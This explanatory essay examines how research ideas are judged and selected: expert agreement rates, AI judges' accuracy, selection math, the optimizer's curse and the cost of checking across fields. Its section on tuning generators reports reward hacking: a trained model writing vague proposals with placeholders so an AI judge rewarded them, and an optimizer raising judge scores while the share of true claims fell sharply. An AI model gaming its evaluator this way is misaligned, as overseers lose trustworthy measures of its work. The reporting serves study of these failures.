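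How often two judges agree puts some limits on their accuracy. When they disagree about which of two ideas is better, exactly one of them is right. If they agree on a share *A* of the pairs, their average accuracy is therefore between (1 − *A*)/2 and (1 + *A*)/2. Judges who agree on 57% of pairs can average at most about 79%, while judges who always agree could be anywhere from 0% to 100% accurate. Adding more judges can cancel out their individual errors, but not a preference they all share.

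### How often experts agree

Reviewers in the 2024 Stanford study agreed little, even though they spent an average of 32 minutes on each review. The researchers repeatedly split each idea's reviewers into two groups at random. They used one group's scores to pick out the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, then checked whether the other group's scores put those ideas on the same side. The two groups agreed 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The same measure gives 66.0% for reviewers at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference, and 71.9% for papers on language models at ICLR 2024. Conference reviewers can see results, which probably makes agreement easier. Each Stanford idea also had only two to four reviewers, and larger groups would have agreed more.

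In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected many more judgements. They took 2,191 published computer-science papers, gave AI systems the titles and abstracts of each paper's references, and asked them to propose a new method from those alone. Then 105 researchers made more than 6,000 comparisons between pairs of proposals, without knowing which systems had written them. To judge overall quality, they chose the idea they would be "more willing to invest time and resources in", which is close to judging pursuit-worthiness.

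At least two experts judged 3,888 of the pairs, and they agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time, counting ties as half. Agreement was lowest for feasibility, at 53.8%. In small pilots with four experts each, agreement averaged 54% in biology and 56% in physics. Chen and colleagues also report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61 for overall quality. Alpha is 0 when judges agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, so 0.61 suggests much closer agreement. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because 56.8% agreement between two equally common answers would give an alpha of only about 0.14. The percentage is easier to interpret and is close to the Stanford result.

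### From single votes to a ranking

To rank the systems, Chen and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952. It gives each system *i* a strength *s*<sub>i</sub>, and the probability that its proposal beats one from system *j* is

*P*(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*s*<sub>i</sub> − *s*<sub>j</sub>)</sup>)

A computer then finds the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. If system A beats B in 30 of 40 comparisons, its odds of winning are 3 to 1, and the best-fitting difference in strength is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. If B beats C by the same margin, the model puts A 2.20 ahead of C and predicts that A would win nine times in ten, even if the two were never compared. The model assumes that one number can describe each system, so it cannot represent a case where A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats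 A.

Bradley-Terry uses the same curve as Co-Scientist's Elo ratings, but Elo updates the ratings after each match, whereas Bradley-Terry fits all the votes at once, so the order of the votes doesn't matter. A difference of 1.10 is about 191 points on the Elo scale. That is roughly the gap between GPT-5.1, which came first with 1,294, and the open model DeepSeek V3.2, which scored 1,100. With that gap, GPT-5.1's proposals should win about three in four comparisons against DeepSeek V3.2's.

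The ranking of systems was far more stable than the individual votes. When Chen and colleagues recalculated it 200 times, each time using a random half of the experts, the new rankings had an average correlation of 0.98 with the original. Each system took part in about 500 comparisons, so much of the disagreement averaged out. This stability helps people choose an ideation system, but it doesn't help a laboratory choose between two ideas with a couple of votes on each.

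Nobody carried out the proposals, so this stability is evidence only of reliability. The experts may also have shared a preference for detail. Between systems with similar ratings, they preferred the longer proposal 55.8% of the time. Adjusting for length changed the ranking noticeably, and the adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with the original. Detail can be a sign of a well-planned project as well as a fluent writer, so the adjustment may remove some real quality along with the bias.

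### How closely AI judges match experts

Chen and colleagues asked 14 language models to judge the same pairs. The best, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, matched the experts' votes on overall quality 72.56% of the time, against 50.57% for random guessing. The next best scored 68.78%, and most of the others were in the low to mid 60s. The models did worst on feasibility, where even Gemini reached only 64.56%.

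Gemini's score and the experts' 0.568 rate of agreement with each other don't seem comparable, so they don't show that Gemini agrees with experts more than experts agree with each other. Suppose each expert votes for the more popular proposal with probability *q*. Two experts then agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which equals 0.568 when *q* is about 0.68. Even a judge that always picked the proposal most experts preferred would therefore match a single expert's vote only about 68% of the time. Gemini scores higher than that, so the agreement figure and the AI judges' scores must differ in the pairs they cover or in how they count votes.

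AI judges also have reliability problems. When Chen and colleagues showed 11 of the models the same proposals in the opposite order, GPT-4o reached the same verdict only 45.0% of the time. The other ten were consistent in 70.6% to 92.5% of cases. In the Stanford study, the agent's own ranker was the best of five AI judges, but it agreed with the expert reviewers less often than the reviewers agreed with one another. The Stanford researchers warned that higher agreement might not help much, since a consistent AI judge could still rely on features unrelated to merit.

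### Matching ideas with later papers

Agreement with experts can show whether an AI judge has research taste only if the experts have it. *HINDSIGHT* (Jiang, 2026) instead compared an AI judge's scores with later research. Meta's Llama 3.3 wrote 200 ideas on ten AI topics. It first received related papers from a search of work published before June 2023 for 100 of the ideas, and only the topic's name for the rest.

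Software then compared the ideas with 27,589 papers published between June 2023 and December 2025. It counted a paper as a match if the cosine similarity of the two embeddings was at least 0.96, and gave each paper an impact score:

*h* = 0.6*c* + 0.4*v*

Here *c* is the paper's citation count, scaled from 0 to 1 across the collection, and *v* is 1 if the paper appeared at one of seven leading conferences and 0 otherwise. An idea's score is the highest *h* among its matches, or 0 if it has none.

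Of the ideas written after a search, 81% matched at least one later paper, compared with 42% of the others. The two groups' average impact scores were 0.297 and 0.119. An AI judge, Qwen3-32B, rated the groups almost equally for overall quality, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Among the ideas written after a search, the judge's novelty ratings had a correlation of −0.29 with the impact scores, so ideas it rated as more novel tended to have lower impact scores. Its feasibility ratings had a correlation of 0.25 with the impact scores. Among the other 100 ideas, the correlation between novelty ratings and impact scores was −0.14, which could be chance.

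Jiang concludes that AI judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. For example, a proposal for a game-theoretic framework received 8.0 from the judge but matched no later paper, while a plan to speed up image generation with a series of linked models received a lower score, 7.33, but resembled a paper that researchers later published.

But the method itself would tend to produce a negative correlation, because most later papers continue earlier work. Even a perfect judge of novelty would probably give high ratings to many ideas that match no later paper. Jiang acknowledges this bias toward conformity. Swanson published the fish-oil idea in 1986 and the trial appeared in February 1989, so a test with the same 30-month window might have scored the idea zero.

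The impact score is also cruder than its formula suggests. The median idea written after a search scored 0.403, and a leading conference paper with no citations earns 0.4, so citations, which measure attention rather than truth, seem to have counted for little. The score mostly reflects whether an idea resembles at least one paper from a leading conference, which is more likely in a crowded field. The resemblance may be loose, because this embedding model gives AI texts similarities between 0.91 and 0.98. Llama's training data also ran to December 2023, six months into the period it was supposed to predict, so the data may have included some of the "later" work.

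The only judge was Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model, so a stronger one might have done better. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that this judge could not identify which ideas were closer to where the field was heading. It is much weaker evidence that a high novelty rating is a bad sign, especially since a correlation of −0.29 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the rankings.

### Two researchers who usually picked the winner

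Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IDEAREWARD*, report a far more encouraging result. They had a language model turn AI papers into "idea cards", each with a title, question, motivation, method and experiment plan, written as if nobody had done the work. Two AI researchers then ranked the cards in 200 groups of two or four, without seeing the results or who wrote the papers, and settled their disagreements by discussion. In 84.5% of the groups, their top choice was the idea whose paper had done best in conference review or in citations, compared with 37.5% expected by chance. The judges also agreed with each other, picking the same card in 80.5% of the groups before any discussion.

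This result suggests research taste, although several features made the test easier than judging fresh proposals. The rules for building the groups favoured clear cases. In a pair based on reviews, for example, one paper had been accepted and the other rejected, with average scores at least half a point apart. In a pair based on citations, one paper had at least twice the citation rate of the other. The two researchers also worked only on papers in their own areas, and may have recognised some well-known ones despite the missing names. One had more than three years of research experience and the other more than one, so their success is weak evidence of how experts in general would do.

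The review results also compare one set of opinions with another. If the two researchers prefer the ideas that conference reviewers preferred, they share the reviewers' taste, but the method may still not work well. Citations are a more independent measure, but the researchers knew which topics had since become popular.

### Whether summaries of finished papers leak the outcome

A summary can give away the outcome even if it contains no results. To prevent this, Xin and colleagues had a language model extract the cards, then replace the names of new methods with plain descriptions. They also checked for leftover names and for wording that suggested completed work. Even so, one of their sample cards includes the claim "It can be proven that" a standard training objective fails under certain conditions, a finding that a real proposal could only have offered as a conjecture.

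Other traces are harder to remove. A finished paper describes the version of the method that was kept after the experiments and leaves out the versions that failed. One sample card, from a paper with 503 citations, specifies exact training settings that the paper's experiments compare with alternatives. The experiment plan can also reveal how thorough the finished work was. Choosing the card that mentions more competing methods picked the accepted paper 57.0% of the time, about as often as GPT-5.5 did as a judge (58.0%).

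Yet the leak can't be very obvious, because the best of 23 existing AI judges chose correctly in just 62.8% of the pairs based on reviews and 60.6% of those based on citations. Xin and colleagues then trained a small model on 19,670 pairs, mostly from earlier papers, and it reached 67.8% and 72.4%. It may have learned something about good ideas, or how to use the traces that remain in such cards. The Stanford follow-up avoided this problem because its reviewers rated proposals before anyone carried them out. Their scores barely predicted the ones given afterward.

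Xin and colleagues also tested AI judges on ideas known not to be novel. They made cards from 50 papers that were already public and asked four AI systems how novel the ideas were. ARIS, which could search the web, found the source paper for 48% of the cards but still rated 42% of the ideas as novel. Intern-Atlas found the source for 80% and rated every idea as novel. The models that failed to recognise disguised copies had not found the originals, but Intern-Atlas usually failed despite having found the source.

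### Predicting which of two methods wins

Wen and colleagues asked which of two AI methods scores higher on a set of standard tests, which avoids relying on opinions or citations. They collected 1,585 pairs of methods from conference papers, taking both results in each pair from the same paper so that the conditions matched. They had a language model summarise the methods and told it to leave out any results. At least one method in each pair was published after June 2024, when the training data of their main model, GPT-4.1, ended.

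Twenty-five researchers made predictions for 45 of the pairs, with five people on each. The majority was right about 22 of them (48.9%), no better than chance. Individual experts sided with the majority in 75.1% of their predictions. That is only slightly above the 68.75% expected if all five voted at random, a figure that exceeds 50% because each expert's own vote counts toward the majority. The experts spent about nine minutes on each prediction and might have done better with more time.

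GPT-4.1 did no better at first, scoring 51.9% on the full set. After training on 6,000 earlier pairs, and with access to related papers, it reached 77%. On the experts' 45 pairs it got 29 right (64.4%), seven more than the experts did. This suggests that the trained model may judge ideas better than the experts, but the sample is small.

Wen and colleagues tested whether the trained model relied on superficial cues. Its accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer method had won, and adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not lead it to pick them. These tests can't rule out subtler traces of the results in the summaries. The best safeguard against such traces was a set of 33 unpublished comparisons from the Stanford follow-up, each between a new idea and an existing method. The model got 21 right, or 63.6%, but random guessing would do at least that well about one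 time in twelve. The descriptions also came, again, from papers written after the experiments. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to pairs from public leaderboards, but it too takes its descriptions from published papers.

### Predictions by the models of late 2026

The surest way to prevent leaks is to test predictions on ideas that did not come from a finished paper. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, did this with five recent models. They chose eight small tasks from past machine-learning competitions, such as predicting taxi fares, and started each with a working program of middling quality. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 then proposed changes to the programs, half meant to improve the score and half meant to look plausible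 but lower it. The same three models coded and ran the changes, producing 269 usable results.

The five models predicted the new score from the idea, the existing program and the exact change to the code. The researchers measured their success by *R*², the share of the variation in the predictions that the actual results account for:

| | *R*² | Right direction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% |
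| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% |

An *R*² of 0.49 corresponds to a correlation of 0.70, far above the near-zero correlations in the Stanford follow-up. Giving the three strongest models more time to reason improved their scores, raising Opus 5.5's *R*² from 0.35 to 0.49. Bansal and colleagues also found no sign that models were more optimistic about their own ideas than about other models' ideas, which eases one worry about systems that grade their own ideas.

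All five models underestimated large changes, and their accuracy varied greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5's predictions had an *R*² of 0.94 for classifying abusive comments but only 0.39 for recognising dog breeds. In the dog-breed task, GPT-6 Astra proposed a much stronger penalty on large values in part of the program, intending to make the score worse. Opus 5.5 predicted a large drop, but the score rose substantially.

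These predictions are a narrow test of research taste. Most of the ideas were small adjustments to a program, and the judges could read the code, which a reviewer of a proposal normally can't. Half of the ideas were meant to hurt performance, so the results probably varied more than they would if all the ideas were meant to help, which makes good and bad ideas easier to tell apart. The competitions are also old and public, so the models may have learned from their training data what tends to work in them. However, each experiment ran only once, and random variation between runs would make even a perfect judge look worse. No human engineers made predictions for comparison.

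## Choosing from thousands of ideas with an imperfect judge

A laboratory that wants a better idea to work on can generate more candidates or judge them more accurately. A comparison using basic probability mostly favours better judgement.

### Number, average and spread

A laboratory that will pursue only one idea can ignore the rest, however bad they are. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats each idea as a random draw from a distribution of quality. The quality of the best idea then depends on the number of ideas, their average quality and how much their quality varies.

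Suppose quality follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with average *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, which measures the spread. The best of *n* independent ideas then has an expected quality of

*μ* + *σ* × *m*(*n*)

Here *m*(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a normal distribution with average 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 1.5 for 10 draws, 2.5 for 100, 3.2 for 1,000 and 3.9 for 10,000, so each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

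Terwiesch and colleagues tested AI ideas for consumer products, which potential buyers can rate. They took 200 ideas that MBA students had proposed in 2021 for products costing college students $50 or less, and had GPT-4, a 2023 model, write 200 more. College-age Americans then rated how likely they were to buy each product. Purchase intent averaged 40.4% for the students' ideas, 46.4% for those GPT-4 wrote without examples, and 49.3% for those it wrote when given six successful past ideas. The spread was similar in all three groups, and GPT-4 wrote 35 of the 40 top-rated ideas.

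A source whose ideas are slightly better on average can have a much larger share of excellent ideas. If two sources' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, and one averages half a standard deviation higher, about 6.7% of its ideas score at least two standard deviations above the weaker source's average, compared with about 2.3% of the weaker source's ideas.

### Adding a judge

The formula so far assumes that someone can recognise the best idea. Let *r* be the correlation between a judge's scores and true quality, so that *r* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one who guesses. Express the scores in standard deviations above or below their average. If scores and quality are jointly normal, an idea with score *s* has an expected quality of *r* × *s* standard deviations above average. With *r* = 0.3, for example, an idea that scores 2 is on average only 0.6 better than a typical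 one. The highest of *n* scores is expected to be *m*(*n*), so the top-scored idea has an expected quality of

*μ* + *r* × *σ* × *m*(*n*)

This table gives its expected lead over the average idea, in standard deviations of quality:

| Ideas | Perfect judge | *r* = 0.6 | *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.31 | 1.16 |

With the weaker judge, going from 100 ideas to 10,000 raises the expected lead from 0.75 to 1.16. Doubling *r* while keeping 100 ideas raises it to 1.50. Matching that with the weaker judge would take about two million ideas.

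These values of *r* are realistic. In this model, a judge picks the better of two random ideas with probability 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π. That is 60% for *r* = 0.3 and 70% for *r* = 0.6, close to what Xin and colleagues measured for the best existing AI judges and for their own trained judge, respectively. Their pairs left out close cases, so *r* is probably lower in an ordinary pool. Xin and colleagues also had the trained judge and GPT-5.5 each pick one of seven AI ideas on 60 topics. When experts had a preference, they chose the trained judge's pick 63% of the time, which could be chance. With only seven ideas, the model predicts that a judge with *r* = 0.6 would pick ideas only about 0.4 standard deviations better than a judge with *r* = 0.3 would.

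Drug companies have faced this trade-off for decades. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) reports that the cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, after inflation, even though chemists could make and screen far more molecules. The paper models drug candidates with the same two normal variables, a test score and the eventual result in patients. Over much of the range examined, raising the correlation between them by 0.1 improved the success rate of the chosen candidates more than testing ten times as many candidates did. The paper hypothesizes that laboratory tests have become worse at predicting results in patients, which would explain much of the rising cost.

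A weak judge also reduces the benefit of variation in idea quality. Suppose source A's ideas have an average quality of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while source B's have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8. With 10,000 ideas from each and a perfect judge, A's best idea is better, at 3.85 against 3.58. With *r* = 0.3, B's top-scored idea is better, at 1.42 against 1.16. A laboratory with a poor judge should usually prefer a source of consistently decent ideas to one that mixes brilliant ideas with bad ones.

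### Four thousand ideas that count as two hundred

In the formula, *m* depends on the number of independent ideas. Copies of an idea have the same quality and, if the judge treats them alike, the same score, so they don't increase *m*. Only 200 of the Stanford agent's 4,000 ideas were distinct according to its own filter, so *m* is 2.75 rather than 3.62. With *r* = 0.3, the top-scored idea has an expected lead of 0.82, compared with 1.09 for 4,000 distinct ideas.

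Partial overlap is harder to count. The average cosine similarity between GPT-4's product ideas was 0.41 to 0.43, compared with 0.22 between the students' ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues then generated up to 1,000 ideas with a later model, GPT-4o, and measured how far each student idea was from the closest AI idea. The average distance fell from 0.546 with 100 AI ideas to 0.478 with 1,000 and was still falling, so the extra ideas were not all repeats. A set of 100 ideas drawn from four companies' models was about as varied as the students' ideas.

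### When good ideas are rare

Averages are less useful if most ideas are worthless and a few succeed. Suppose 1 idea in 1,000 is good, and a judge passes 90% of the good ideas but also 5% of the bad ones. Out of 100,000 ideas, the judge passes 90 of the 100 good ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 bad ones, so only 1.8% of the 5,085 ideas that pass are good.

People often expect a much higher figure because they overlook the base rate, the share of good ideas in the original pool. The effect is easiest to calculate with odds:

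odds after judging = odds before × (share of good ideas passed / share of bad ideas passed)

Here the odds that an idea is good start at 1 to 999, and the judge's approval multiplies them by 0.90/0.05, or 18, to give about 1 to 55. The laboratory now has to test about 57 ideas for each good one instead of 1,000. When good ideas are rare, a judge's most valuable skill is rejecting bad ones. Catching every good idea would raise the share of good ideas among those approved only from 1.8% to 2.0%, while passing 0.5% of bad ideas instead of 5% would raise it to 15%.

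Generating more ideas doesn't raise this share. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, considers a system that generates *N* answers and submits a random one of those its judge accepts. If *a* is the chance that an answer is both correct and accepted, and *s* the chance that it is accepted at all, the system submits a correct answer with probability

(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*N*</sup>)

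As *N* grows, this approaches *a*/*s*, which in the example is the same 1.8%. Similar ceilings appear in practice. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small 2024 model, solved 98% of a set of mathematics problems at least once in 10,000 attempts each, but its most common answer was correct for only about 43%. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) likewise found that common ways of choosing among a model's answers stopped improving before 100 attempts.

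An accepted answer is also less likely to be correct if it took many attempts to get one, because bad answers had more chances to be wrongly accepted. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives this and finds the same pattern when experts recheck accepted answers. How much this matters depends on the harm a mistake does. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) finds, in a model, that if a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, the best number of attempts is zero for almost every language model considered.

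### Why the top-scored idea disappoints

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) explain why chosen options tend to turn out worse than expected, even if the estimates are unbiased. Suppose three options all have a true value of 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The option with the highest estimate is then the one with the highest error, and its estimate will be 0.85 on average. With 30 options, the average rises to about 2.

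The disappointment is smaller when the options differ in true value, because the one with the highest estimate is then often the best. In Smith and Winkler's corrected figures (2007), it falls to 0.54 if the three true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 if they are three apart.

In the model with a judge, someone who takes the top score at face value overestimates the idea's quality by (1 − *r*) × *m*(*n*). With *r* = 0.3 and 100 ideas, they expect an idea 2.5 standard deviations above average and get one 0.75 above. With 10,000 ideas, they expect 3.85 and get 1.16, so the idea is better but the overestimate is larger.

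The product study shows how much a rating can depend on luck. Terwiesch and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the students' 200 ideas, and new raters scored both versions, but no rater saw both versions of the same idea. The average rating barely changed, but the correlation between the two versions' ratings was only 0.53. If the difference is mostly noise, an idea rated 20 points above average should score only about 11 points above average when other people rate it. So some of the 40 top-rated products were probably there by luck, whoever proposed them.

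The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that choosing the idea with the top score can still be the best decision. The mistake is to believe the score. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each score towards the average, which in this model means multiplying it by *r*. This corrects the expectations, and it can change the order only if some scores are more reliable than others. For example, an idea that scores 2.0 from a judge with *r* = 0.3 has an expected quality of 0.6, while one that scores 1.5 from a panel with *r* = 0.6 has an expected quality of 0.9. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd and colleagues, 2026) reports that a method of this kind reduced the bias in simulations and in real evaluations at Meta.

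### Tuning a generator to please its judge

Tuning a generator to raise the judge's scores can make the judge less accurate, whereas the optimizer's curse does not. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

A generator trained on a judge's scores, as IdeaScientist's agents were, can learn the judge's biases. In an ordinary pool of ideas, features such as length and technical vocabulary may correlate with quality, so a judge that favours them can still be informative. Once the generator learns to produce those features without the quality, the *r* measured on the ordinary pool no longer applies.

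Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Debate as Reward*, saw this happen while training a small model to propose research methods. An AI judge compared each proposal with the abstract of a published paper on the same question and rewarded a match. The model learned to write very long or very vague proposals, and to leave a placeholder, such as "the answer part", where the idea should have been. The judge, which could see the abstract, filled in the missing idea while reasoning, found that its own version matched, and gave the reward.

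The team replaced the single judge with two AI analysts who debated each proposal and a third model that decided. On 177 proposals labelled by experts, 85% of the single judge's approvals were correct, compared with 100% for the new system. But the team had tried more than fifty sets of instructions and used the same 177 proposals to assess its changes, so the perfect score may be inflated by the optimizer's curse.

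In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, Yang and Shi (2026) used computer-checkable hypotheses to measure the damage more exactly. They took two public tables of results from thousands of neural networks and asked models for claims about them, such as that one design change helps more when another part of the network has a certain setting. An AI optimizer then revised the models' instructions to raise an AI judge's scores for novelty and quality.

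The judge's scores rose, but the share of true claims fell by between 46% and 68%, depending on the table and model. On one table, Claude Opus 5.5's average score rose from 8.2 to 10.0 out of 20, while its share of true claims fell from 90% to 42%. The revised instructions banned two kinds of claim "because experts find them obvious", and these were the kinds most often true. Yang and Shi tuned only one set of instructions this way, so the size of the fall may not be typical.

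### Where the normal model fails

The formula assumes that *r* is the same at every level of quality. Xin and colleagues found that most existing AI judges could separate the worst rejected papers from other rejected ones but had trouble telling good papers from better ones. For such judges, a correlation measured on the whole pool would overstate how well they choose among the leading candidates, where the choice matters most.

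The normal distribution also makes extreme values very rare. If a few ideas are worth thousands of times as much as a typical one, the average in standard deviations is a poor guide to what a search could find. And if a judge's errors are more extreme than the real differences between ideas, the very highest scores will mostly be errors. Iyengar shows that, with enough candidates, whether picking the top score works depends only on how often the very highest scores belong to correct answers. On one set of mathematics problems, picking the answer with the highest combined score from many AI judges was right 86% to 93% of the time, better than accepting or rejecting answers by an AI judge's verdict. On a set of hard science questions, it was right only about 43% of the time, worse than using the verdict of one randomly chosen judge.

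Scannell and Bosley repeated their analysis with other distributions and got results that were often, but not always, similar. The advantage of a better judge over a larger pool is therefore likely to hold fairly widely, but the table's exact figures apply only to normal distributions.

### Staged tests and extra judges

A laboratory can use a quick test to reject most ideas and a more careful one on those that remain. If the tests make independent errors, their effects on the odds multiply. In the rare-success example, a second judge with the same accuracy would pass 81 of the 90 remaining good ideas and about 250 of the 4,995 bad ones, raising the share of good ideas from 1.8% to 24%. If the second judge makes the same errors as the first, the share stays at 1.8%.

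Each stage also loses some good ideas. Scannell and Bosley compared a single test that correlates at 0.9 with the final result against three successive tests that each correlate at 0.6 with that result and with one another. Finding one success took 14 candidates with the single test and 70 with the three. They also found that adding a second test can lower the share of successes among the chosen candidates if it mostly repeats the first test and predicts the result poorly.

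Averaging several judges has the same limitation. If *k* judges each have correlation *r* with quality, and any two of them have correlation *c* with each other, their average score has a correlation of

*r* × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*))

With *r* = 0.3, five judges with independent errors reach about 0.58. Five judges with similar tastes (*c* = 0.6) reach only 0.36, and adding more could never raise that above 0.39. AI judges share many errors. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. Using nine verdicts instead of one barely helped on those problems, but it raised success on the science questions by 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points. Judges from different companies may help expose tuning. GPT-6 Astra also rated Yang and Shi's tuned claims as more novel, but it rated their quality lower in all six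 comparisons.

### Random audits and small trials

A laboratory can measure how good its judge is by testing a random sample of ideas, including some that the judge rejected. Testing only the top-scored ideas would not reveal the good ones it missed. If 100 ideas are tested and the correlation between the judge's scores and the test results is 0.3, the true value is probably between 0.1 and 0.5. This estimate is rough but precise enough to identify a useless judge. Random testing works poorly when success is very rare. If 1 idea in 1,000 is good, a random sample of 100 has a 90% chance of containing none. Yang and Shi suggest checking whatever part of the output can be checked, which would have immediately revealed the problem with their tuned generator.

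The laboratory should repeat the audit when it changes the generator, because a stronger model's mistakes can be harder to detect. Iyengar found that a standard set of software tests passed 1.5% of the incorrect programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak older model, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o.

Random choice is a useful baseline for any judge. Zhang (2026), in *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation*, had a small model write 16 ideas on each of ten topics and then improve four per topic. Choosing the four at random gave 22.2 strong, distinct ideas per run, and choosing them for promise and variety gave 23.7. Ranking the ideas without improving any gave no strong, distinct ideas. The same small model wrote and judged the ideas, so these results are weak evidence about quality, but they show that a selection method may do little better than chance.

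A laboratory can learn things from small trial experiments that no judge could learn from a proposal. Yang and Shi let models design 100 small experiments and read the results before making their claims. With the real results, GPT-6 Astra made more true claims that other models had not expected than it did with shuffled or missing results, so it was using the information. But on one table, simply asking it for 40 claims instead of ten worked as well and cost less. On the other, its share of true claims fell from 69% without experiments to 50% with them, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's fell from 79% to 45%. Each experiment there changed a single network, and Sonnet often based its claims on results that did not hold for networks in general. A small trial helps a laboratory choose between ideas only if its result resembles the result of the full test.

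## How the cost of checking differs between fields

Whether a laboratory can afford small trials depends on its field. Checking an idea means finding out whether it is right, by proof, experiment or argument. A check costs money, takes time to give an answer, and has an error rate, which includes both wrong ideas that pass and right ideas that fail.

The time a check takes matters as well as its price, because it limits how often an ideation agent can learn from a result and try again. In 30 days, a half-hour check allows 1,440 consecutive rounds, a three-week cell experiment allows one, and most clinical trials produce no result. Running experiments in parallel lets a laboratory test more ideas in each round but doesn't increase the number of rounds.

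A check can show that an idea is correct without showing whether it is worth having. For example, it is true that 3,418 plus 5,077 is 8,495, but this is of no research interest.

The prices and delays in this table are rough orders of magnitude:

| Field | Usual check | Price | Delay | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked mathematics | A program verifies every step | Cents to hundreds of dollars | Minutes to a day | The proved statement is not the intended one |
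| Informal mathematics | Specialists read the proof | Hours to weeks of expert time | Days to months | Readers miss a gap or an earlier solution |
| Laboratory biology | Experiments on cells, then animals and patients | Thousands of dollars for cells, millions for patients | Weeks for cells, years for patients | Cells respond but patients do not |
| Conceptual work | Specialists argue about it | Expert time | No fixed end | Unknown, as there is no settled answer to compare with |

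### Mathematics that a computer can check

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Computers normally do the checking because there are too many steps for a person. In the language Lean, an author writes a theorem's statement and then its proof, and a program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows. The check is the same whether the author is a person or a model.

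Two results from late 2026 had such proofs. The first concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle about variables that are each true or false. The goal is to determine whether any assignment meets every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true". With *n* variables there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> assignments. Some methods are faster than trying them all, but in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that for some constant *c* > 0, every method needs at least about 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps in the worst case. Computer scientists used this assumption to argue that many other problems are hard.

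The hypothesis is false. An internal Claude model found the core of a faster algorithm on 16 October 2026, after writing 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words) with no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The company's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis independently, and both companies had their results formalized in Lean. The main factor in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, which Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, is

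2<sup>*O*(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*))</sup>

The *O* notation omits a constant factor. As *n* grows, log log *n* / √(log *n*) shrinks towards 0, so the exponent eventually drops below *cn* for any constant *c* > 0.

The second result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude and directed the work. Alpöge had two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting and guided Claude to a comparable one, where Claude took over much of the technical work. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean.

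The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof.

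Sutherland (2026), *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent checker took about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and the fastest took just over three minutes on 64. At an assumed price of five cents per thread per hour, these runs would cost about $1.85 and 17 cents. Compiling a large proof can be harder than checking it. Anthropic's 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem exhausted the memory of a mathematician's own computer, so Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

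Most of the expense falls on whoever finds and writes the proof. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave each of five AI models 68 open problems and up to $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the others solved none. Astra's budget for the whole set was $20,400, or about $10,000 per solution. These results may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument but fail to formalize it, for instance if Mathlib lacks the standard results it needs.

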